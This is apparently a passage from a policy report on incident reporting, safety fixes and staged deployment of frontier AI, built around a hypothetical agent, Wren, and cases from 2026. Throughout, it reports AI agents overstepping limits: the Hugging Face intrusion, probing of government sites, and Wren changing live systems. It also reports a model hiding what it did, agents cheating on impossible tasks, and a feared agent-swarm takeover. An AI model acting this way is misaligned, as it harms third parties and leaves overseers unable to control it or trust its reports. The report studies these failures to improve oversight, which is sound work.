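The safe harbour changes Larkfield's decision only when the chance of discovery is between 29 and 86 percent. Over nearly all of that range, the victims would expect more money if Larkfield stayed silent and risked discovery. The safe harbour benefits the people whom the next failure would have hurt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related objection, that a developer's other duties would get their force from liability for severe harms,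 with no blanket safe harbour.

A narrower safe harbour could protect the company's analysis of an event but not the underlying facts. US law does something similar for air crashes. In suits for damages, the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause are not admissible, but its investigators' factual findings are. IAPS also suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so that a company could not gain protection with a misleading report. Nobody has good figures for how often companies stay silent about incidents or how often outsiders find out, which is a reason to run a pilot first, as GovAI proposes.

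Confidential filing, which California already uses, does not change liability but makes the report harder for plaintiffs to obtain. The objection is that other developers with the same weakness may never hear of it, and that outsiders cannot check whether officials acted on a report.

Anonymised sharing lets other developers learn from an incident without naming the company involved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting timely, actionable information to the right people in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). But the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs, so a detailed account would often identify the lab that wrote it. Removing enough detail to prevent that could also remove what other developers need to find the same fault.

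Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent. A 2015 US law protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack, and in November 2026 associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Those companies mostly share information about attacks by outsiders, whereas an AI developer would be describing a failure of its own product. The developer has more to lose, so it probably needs stronger protection to report frankly.

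### Checking the fix

OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring and the isolation of its test environments (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). These changes address problems the company found, but the August inquiry provides no independent evidence that they work.

Someone can test a fix by recreating the conditions of the incident. Suppose Wren used to change the live system in 20 percent of tasks where the practice copy failed to load, and after retraining it leaves the live system unchanged in 20 such tasks. An unchanged model would do that only about 1 percent of the time (0.8<sup>20</sup>), so the retraining almost certainly had some effect. But a model that still changed the live system in 10 percent of tasks would pass the same test about 12 percent of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). To show with 95 percent confidence that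 the rate is below 1 percent, Larkfield would need 299 clean trials.

The trials should also vary the situation. If Larkfield retrained Wren only on payroll databases, Wren might pass every payroll test and still change a hospital's live prescriptions. An outside tester who chooses the cases is more likely to notice this problem than the engineers who designed the fix.

The Hugging Face case produced at least one lesson that other developers can use. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks led the agents to look for ways to cheat. Any developer can check its own tests for impossible tasks and watch agents more closely when they get stuck. Other developers know about this finding only because OpenAI chose to let the researchers publish it. Under GovAI's last recommendation, sharing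 such a lesson would be routine, and someone would check that the developer had also fixed its own tests.

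## Forms of delayed, restricted and staged deployment

A week before the launch of Wren 2, Larkfield's engineers find that the new model, like the old one, changes live systems when a practice copy fails to load. Larkfield could launch on time, abandon the model, or choose something in between. News reports tend to call all these intermediate options delays or slowdowns, although they stop different things and produce different evidence.

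| Option | What the developer does | Whether it can change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Moves the launch to a later date | Yes, until the launch |
| Restricted release | Gives access only to users it has vetted | Yes, it can add or remove users |
| Staged deployment | Widens access in steps, each depending on what the previous one showed | Yes, it can stop or go back a step |
| Reduced abilities | Blocks some requests, or leaves dangerous material out of training | Yes, but retraining takes much longer than lifting a block |
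| Withdrawal | Ends access to a model it has already released | Yes, it can restore access |
| Shelving | Drops its plan to release a model | Yes, while it keeps the weights |
| Pause in development | Stops some or all training and internal testing | Yes, though it has lost the time |

The last column assumes that the model runs on the developer's own servers. If Larkfield publishes Wren 2's weights, anyone can copy them, run them offline and train them further, and the company cannot get the copies back. Even withdrawing a hosted model stops only future use, because people keep the videos they have made with it and still know about the software flaws they have found.

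During a delay, Larkfield learns only what its own testers and contractors find. In a restricted release, it also learns what outside customers do with the model, but those customers have been vetted, so a month without misuse by 50 accountancy firms is little evidence of what criminals would do.

In the strict sense, a deployment is staged only if expanding access depends on meeting a condition. Larkfield might open Wren 2 to 50 firms for a month, then expand to 5,000 only if none of the 50 finds that Wren 2 has changed a live system without being asked. If Larkfield plans to admit the 5,000 whatever the 50 find, the first month is a restricted release with an end date.

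### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but published only those of a version about a twelfth that size. OpenAI had no record of misuse, but its staff had seen how fluent the text was and worried that people would use the model for fake news articles, impersonation and spam.

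OpenAI published two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Its November announcement, *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*, cites a Cornell University survey in which readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI also said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The survey bears directly on the final step, because it suggested that the full model would add little to what people could already do with the August version. The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence, since OpenAI had not yet published the full model. Withholding it also offered less protection after Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own version of the full-size model in August. OpenAI could have stopped at any step, but because it published the weights each time, it could not have withdrawn a model it had already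 released.

### Restricting users and restricting abilities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. The company made this decision itself, to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This evidence was much stronger than the evidence for GPT-2, which commenters quoted by InfoQ (2026) brought up when they asked whether the warnings were marketing.

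The partners in the programme, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never published one before without selling the model.

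The restriction on this particular model stayed in place. WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that its eventual goal was for users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". InfoQ adds that Anthropic meant to use its findings in later Claude releases.

Those later releases restrict abilities as well as users. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable, the public version, declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to another Claude model. Mythos relaxes those safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers. Fable therefore still has the underlying abilities, and restricting them depends entirely on how well the safeguards work.

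The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to weaken its model's hacking ability itself. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the new model's gain. One likely reason is that much of what a hacker needs to know is also ordinary programming knowledge.

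Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, it could still have switched the model off or added filters. Once the weights were public, removing material from training had one advantage over Anthropic's method, because people who run the model themselves can bypass a company's filters, but doing so does not supply knowledge the model never learned. They can still train the model further on the missing material. How much protection remains depends on how much skill and money that takes, and the 81 percent score does not measure either.

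### The US government's access before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order which, according to Fortune (2026), directed federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before broader release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On paper, then, officials could test a model and tell its developer what they found, but the developer would still decide when to launch.

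Ten days later the government used a different power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Anthropic disputed the order but disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. To keep serving Americans, it would presumably have had to check every user's nationality.

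The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* cites Anthropic's account that officials were concerned about reported ways to jailbreak the models. The decision had no interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that none was required.

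Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports his explanation that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

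One working jailbreak was enough to support the concern behind the order, but lifting it on safety grounds required claiming that no such jailbreak remained under the improved safeguards. Without knowing what officials tested, outsiders could not tell whether Fable was safer on 1 July or the government had become more willing to accept the risk.

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as High, which is below Critical.

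The preview opened to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a wider launch on 7 July, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, ending 13 days of restricted access.

### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

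Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the executive order's early-access arrangement is a licensing system in practice, although the order calls it voluntary. A company that received a request in late June had just seen the government force a competitor to take its best models offline, so it had good reason to treat the request as a condition of launching.

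OpenAI's behaviour fits this reading fairly well. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. He also said that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", which leads The Decoder to question how voluntary the review was. OpenAI publicly objected to making the process permanent, saying that it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

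Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, and nobody has shown that officials threatened it with an export order. A company might also agree to a two-week preview because it wants good relations with the government or shares its concerns. The argument is easier to make for Anthropic, which needed a licence, although for exports and not for releasing a model.

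The arrangement gives companies less certainty in one respect than an ordinary licensing system. Licence applicants can usually read the criteria, learn how long a decision should take, and appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so a developer planning its next launch can't easily tell which test result would lead to a request for a preview, or which would end one.

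### Pauses and a shelved model at OpenAI

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to strengthen and attack-test its research systems and to monitor more of its training.

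OpenAI slowed further after a capability evaluation. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August, when those requirements were in place. The pause therefore had a fairly concrete end condition, though OpenAI both set the condition and judged its own compliance.

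In the meantime, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face intrusion. The test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed tempting but off-limits targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results are evidence about the models' own tendencies, at least in that situation.

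Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first only to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI gave access to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later.

On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This condition is much vaguer than the one in August, and an outsider could not use it to check whether the company had restarted too early.

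Three days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in reporting its work to users. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had sometimes hidden what it had or had not done, and had used outside tools without asking permission.

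The result is a comparison, so it doesn't show how often GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved. The model could have fallen short of the high standard set by GPT-6 Astra and still behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on public sale since July. By September, OpenAI may have been rejecting behaviour that it would have accepted in June.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay, while Gangwar calls it a cancellation. "Shelving" fits better than either, because OpenAI dropped the launch but kept the model's technical base. According to Begeek's *GPT-6.1 Astra ne respecte pas les standards de sécurité d’OpenAI* (2026), the company planned to correct the problems before using that base in later models. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

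### Which cases were staged

| Case | Form | What prompted it | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Steps by model size | Fluent text and fear of misuse | OpenAI | Full weights public after nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted release | Thousands of serious software flaws found | Anthropic | No general release; later public models had blocks |
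| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Withdrawal | Reported jailbreaks | Commerce Secretary | Controls lifted after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June | Restricted release | Security concerns | White House offices asked; OpenAI agreed | Public after 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | Pause and delay, then wider access in steps | An intrusion by other models; possible Critical capability | OpenAI | Release began on 3 September |
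| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Shelving | Worse results in two alignment tests | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra released instead |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Reduced abilities | Concern about misuse | Moonshot | Weights public after 12 days |

The release of GPT-2 comes closest to staged deployment in the strict sense. OpenAI widened access in four steps, studied each version while it was in use, and cited its findings when it took the last step. It had not said in advance which findings would make it stop, so even this case only partly meets the definition.

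GPT-6 Astra's development was conditional, since the largest training run waited for new security requirements. Its release is harder to classify because OpenAI announced the order in which people would get access, but not which findings from testers would delay wider access.

GPT-5.6 also reached the public in steps. Altman hoped for a broad release a couple of weeks after the preview if everything went smoothly, which suggests the release was conditional. But nobody outside the company and the government knew what would have counted as a problem. The same question applies to the 12 days before Moonshot published its weights, which were a stage only if something that happened during them could have stopped the upload.

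Mythos Preview was a restricted release that Anthropic did not plan to widen. It could still be seen as part of a staged release across several models, in which Anthropic learned from a restricted model and then sold the public a successor with blocks, Fable. This would be staging in the strict sense only if bad results with Mythos Preview would have kept Fable off the market.

Such cases are hard to settle from outside because a release in which every step goes ahead looks the same whether or not the steps depended on evidence. A developer cancelling a step is the clearest sign that the step did depend on evidence. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the table whose test results stopped a planned launch, and those results came from inside the company, before any customer had used the model.

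## When the evidence justifies slower or staged deployment

Larkfield's engineers know that Wren 2 changes live systems when a practice copy fails to load, but they don't know what else might go wrong once customers use it. One manager wants to fix the known fault and then open Wren 2 to 50 accountancy firms for two weeks before anyone else gets access. Her argument depends on five premises, and the three governance tools support some of them better than others.

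| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The evidence before release leaves a material chance of serious harm | Capability evaluations, alignment tests, incidents with earlier models |
| More time or limited exposure would produce evidence that changes the estimate | Further evaluations during a delay; incident reports and logs during a stage |
| That evidence arrives before harm that nobody can undo | Past incident reports, which show how long failures took to surface |
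| Someone has committed in advance to act on it | Published policies, contracts and laws; evaluations can supply the threshold |
| Waiting costs less than it gains | Incident investigations for the size of the harm; economic data for the cost of delay |

Provenance is mainly relevant to harms from synthetic content and to tracing. If Larkfield were worried about fraudsters using Wren 2's videos, marks on the files could help it connect a fraud to the model during the first stage, but they would not reveal a wrongly edited payroll.

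### Putting the premises together

Let *p* be the chance that Wren 2 has a serious fault that nobody has found, *s* the chance that the first stage reveals it, *t* the chance that this happens in time, and *a* the chance that Larkfield then acts. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If *L* is the loss that acting would prevent and *C* is the cost of waiting, including false alarms, the stage is worthwhile when

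*p* × *s* × *t* × *a* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *p* is 5 percent, *s* is 60 percent, *t* is 50 percent and *a* is 80 percent. Suppose also that the loss would be $1 billion and that waiting two weeks would cost $14 million. The stage would then prevent $12 million of harm on average, so it wouldn't be worth the cost. If Larkfield's managers bind themselves to act, *a* rises to 100 percent and the expected benefit rises to $15 million, just enough to justify the wait.

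A chance of harm is therefore "material" when it is high enough to justify the cost of the stage. That threshold is *p* = *C* / (*s* × *t* × *a* × *L*), which is 5.8 percent without the commitment and 4.7 percent with it. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high. If Larkfield expected to pay for a tenth of the harm, its threshold without the commitment would be 58 percent, although the danger to everyone else would be the same.

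Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely for a real model. But they are multiplied together, so the argument fails if any of the four chances is close to zero.

### What testing leaves open

Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releases partly by pointing to upper bounds on a model's risk, but suitable tests for such bounds are becoming scarce, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and also getting harder to measure.

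The case for delaying a strong new model is stronger when testers can name a harm and point to something that makes it plausible, such as the model's success on a dangerous task or an incident with an earlier model, than when they are only unsure whether it is safe. Testers can never rule out all harm, so a rule that delayed every model they were unsure about would delay all of them.

OpenAI had both kinds of evidence about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI announced on 1 September that it now believed the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The extra work took less than four weeks and settled the question, which supports the premise that more time can produce useful evidence.

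Whether slower deployment reduces risk depends on what people can study in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

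### How much a clean first stage shows

Suppose the 50 firms run 100,000 tasks on Wren 2 in two weeks and find no incidents. By the zero-success formula, the true incident rate is below about 0.003 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That still allows up to about 30,000 incidents in a billion tasks. If customers give Wren 2 five million tasks a day, it would reach a billion in 200 days.

The calculation also assumes that the firms notice every incident. If they detect only one in five, the clean stage puts an upper limit of 0.003 percent on the rate of *detected* incidents, and the true rate could be five times as high, or 150,000 incidents in a billion tasks.

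| Tasks in the stage, with no incident found | Incidents possible in a billion tasks, if firms detect all | If they detect one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 30 million | 100 | 500 |

The 50 firms complete 100,000 tasks every two weeks, so they would need more than 11 years to complete 30 million. The general public would complete that many in six days. A small first stage therefore cannot show that incidents are very rare, but it is more useful to Larkfield if access then widens gradually. After a stage of *n* tasks with no detected incidents, the incident rate is at most about 3/*n*. If the next stage is *k* times as large, Larkfield should expect no more than 3*k* incidents in it, or 15*k* if firms detect only one in five. Going straight from 100,000 tasks to a billion makes *k* 10,000, which gives the figure of 30,000 incidents.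 If the next stage is only ten times as large, the limit is 30.

These limits hold only if later customers use Wren 2 the way the first 50 firms did. Accountants who agreed to a trial may write clearer instructions and keep better backups than most people.

Adding tasks does not help detect failures that take a long time to surface. A two-week stage would miss failures that take two months to find. Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. If Wren 2's errors took that long to surface, Larkfield could collect 600,000 tasks in a 12-week stage, but only the 100,000 from the first two weeks would be old enough for their errors to have surfaced. Searching the logs for errors instead of waiting for customers to complain would shorten the delay.

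### Evidence that arrives too late

Larkfield can correct a wrong payment or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo a death or recall published weights. Staged deployment is useful against such irreversible harms only if less serious problems appear first as a warning.

Developers often look for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if enough time passes between the two and tests are frequent enough to catch the precursor first. The two might also appear together if both depend on a third factor.

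The faster models improve, the more often developers need to test them. One measure of progress is *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first phase of training, so lower is better. OpenAI has published this figure for 13 models, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer that used to test its models every three months would now have to test every 13 days to see the same fall in loss between tests. The data come from one company, and a given fall in loss may not add the same amount of danger each time, but a testing schedule from 2025 is probably too slow.

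A more basic objection is that harm can occur during internal testing, before any stage begins, as it did in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Delaying a public launch would not have prevented any of this, and longer testing might have given the agents more time to do it.

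The best reply is to start the stages earlier. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without internet access and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

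A fast stop helps only after a person or an automatic monitor has detected the problem, and in July OpenAI learned of it only from the victim. The automatic monitor is therefore more important than the 35-second stop time, and outsiders have little evidence so far of how much it misses.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, also calls for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats a full safety case, with the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal to work towards.

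### Thresholds that trigger a slowdown

Developers who see worrying results just before a launch have strong reasons to explain them away. A threshold fixed in advance makes that harder. Barnett and Thiergart describe "red lines", capability levels at which development must stop, and "yellow lines", beyond which it may continue only with extreme caution.

When GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level, the company's policy required stronger safeguards but allowed release, which began two days after the announcement. Someone who expected "Critical" to mean "do not release" could see this as a broken promise, even though the policy provided for it. A threshold needs a stated consequence as well as a number. OpenAI judged its own compliance, but preferably the judge would be someone who does not profit from the launch.

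In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argues that evaluators kept publishing alarming results and developers kept releasing the models anyway, so everyone was getting used to inaction. He argues that the releases were a scandal if the results indicated serious danger, but that if they only indicated a trend, the drama around them gave sceptics a reason to discount later, more serious warnings. He suggests that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, from no release to release without limits, and should specify whether the concern is the current model or future ones.

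OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, so evaluations can now stop a launch. But developers can still come to treat repeated warnings as normal if they remain free to ignore them.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that several companies could adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI published its own loss figures, which gave competitors a clearer view of its position. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki thought publishing them was worthwhile despite this disadvantage.

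Researchers measure the loss by recording the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test text and averaging the negative logarithms of those probabilities. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to that average. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its loss is ln 8, or 2.08, and its perplexity is 8.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 summarises them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in the later reinforcement learning phase. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o3 scored 149.

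Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite.

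That trick would be obvious, but a milder version might not be. Suppose a developer divides the probability of tokens containing a Z by 1,000, and one token in 100 of the test text contains a Z. The loss rises by 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07. If OpenAI's figures also use natural logarithms, this would hide more than five months of progress at the 2026 rate. Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the developer has hidden.

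The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) warns in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an *overhang*, which a company could apply all at once when the limit ended, or which somebody could steal.

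Larsen and colleagues still support the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's proposal does not provide for one. They argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination is better for deciding when to slow down, since the danger depends on how a model's abilities compare with people's ability to oversee it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already reported figures in September on AI's share of the company's research, the oversight of its agents and its use of computing power.

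A threshold for a single release can be tied much more closely to the harm. Larkfield could state in writing that if any of the 50 firms finds an unrequested change to a live system, Larkfield will admit no new customers until an outside tester has approved the fix.

### What waiting costs

Delay also harms people. Amodei, who argues for slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman list scientific discoveries, treatments and cyber defence among the benefits of AI. They call it imperative to keep building smarter systems, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

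Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises some critics' view that delay is itself dangerous because defences against misuse need hands-on experience. This is a good argument against withholding a model from everyone, but a weaker one against a restricted release, since Anthropic's partners gained that experience with Mythos Preview while the model was closed to everyone else.

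How much a delay harms users depends on the kind of delay. In a two-week stage, 50 firms get access immediately and the others wait two weeks, so Larkfield can reduce the harm by first admitting the people who would benefit most. An open-ended pause is harder to justify, because the harm keeps growing and the pause may not keep producing new evidence.

Rivals may not wait, and how much this weakens the case for delay depends on who would cause the harm. If criminals could use a competitor's equally capable model, Larkfield's delay prevents little misuse, and the loss *L* in the inequality shrinks accordingly. But if the danger is that Wren 2 will damage its own customers' systems, Larkfield's delay still protects those customers, because a rival's launch does not make Wren 2 safer.

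Competition also limits how long a company will wait voluntarily. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a law that would require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days and would also bind competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence but doesn't support the fear that investors punish any delay.

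### The pacing debate of 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI said its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary; they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

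OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a first-day count in which signatories made up about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki. The signatures are good evidence that some of the people who know most about these systems want the option to slow down, but they don't show what most employees think.

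The statement mainly concerns the premise about commitment. Its signatories write that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement too soft. He doubts that the security measures and oversight it names would help once AI systems seriously begin to improve themselves. If he is right, a delay to put those measures in place would not change the estimate of the risk, so the case for a short delay fails and the case for a complete stop becomes stronger.

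Amodei went further than the statement in September by calling for companies to slow down now. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of infected computers. His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legislation that would include speed limits.

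Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. A speed limit can protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect. That is a stronger reason to have someone outside the industry set the limit than to have no limit.

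### Slowing down together and antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so customers may have grounds to sue if several companies agree to delay their products. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Geoff Penington of OpenAI had mentioned antitrust when he signed the July statement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

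The objection has some force, because companies that promise to move slowly for safety could also be protecting their profits. But it doesn't apply to a company that stages its own release, and it is weaker against companies that reach similar decisions independently, which may be why Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something companies could adopt "individually". Those companies would still face some legal risk, since courts can infer an agreement from indirect evidence. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait would be safer, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other.

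### Conditions for waiting

Each premise leads to a condition that a developer or regulator can check before it slows a release.

| Premise | Condition |
|---|---|
| A material chance of harm remains | Testers can name the harm, and a test result or past incident makes it plausible |
| New evidence would change the estimate | The developer has written down which result would change its decision, and the delay or stage is large enough to produce it |
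| The evidence arrives in time | The stage lasts longer than such failures usually take to surface, and the developer can still withdraw the model |
| Someone will act | The threshold, the consequence and the judge are public before the results come in |
| Waiting costs less than it gains | The delay has an end date or a testable end condition, and the estimate leaves out harm that rivals' models would cause anyway |

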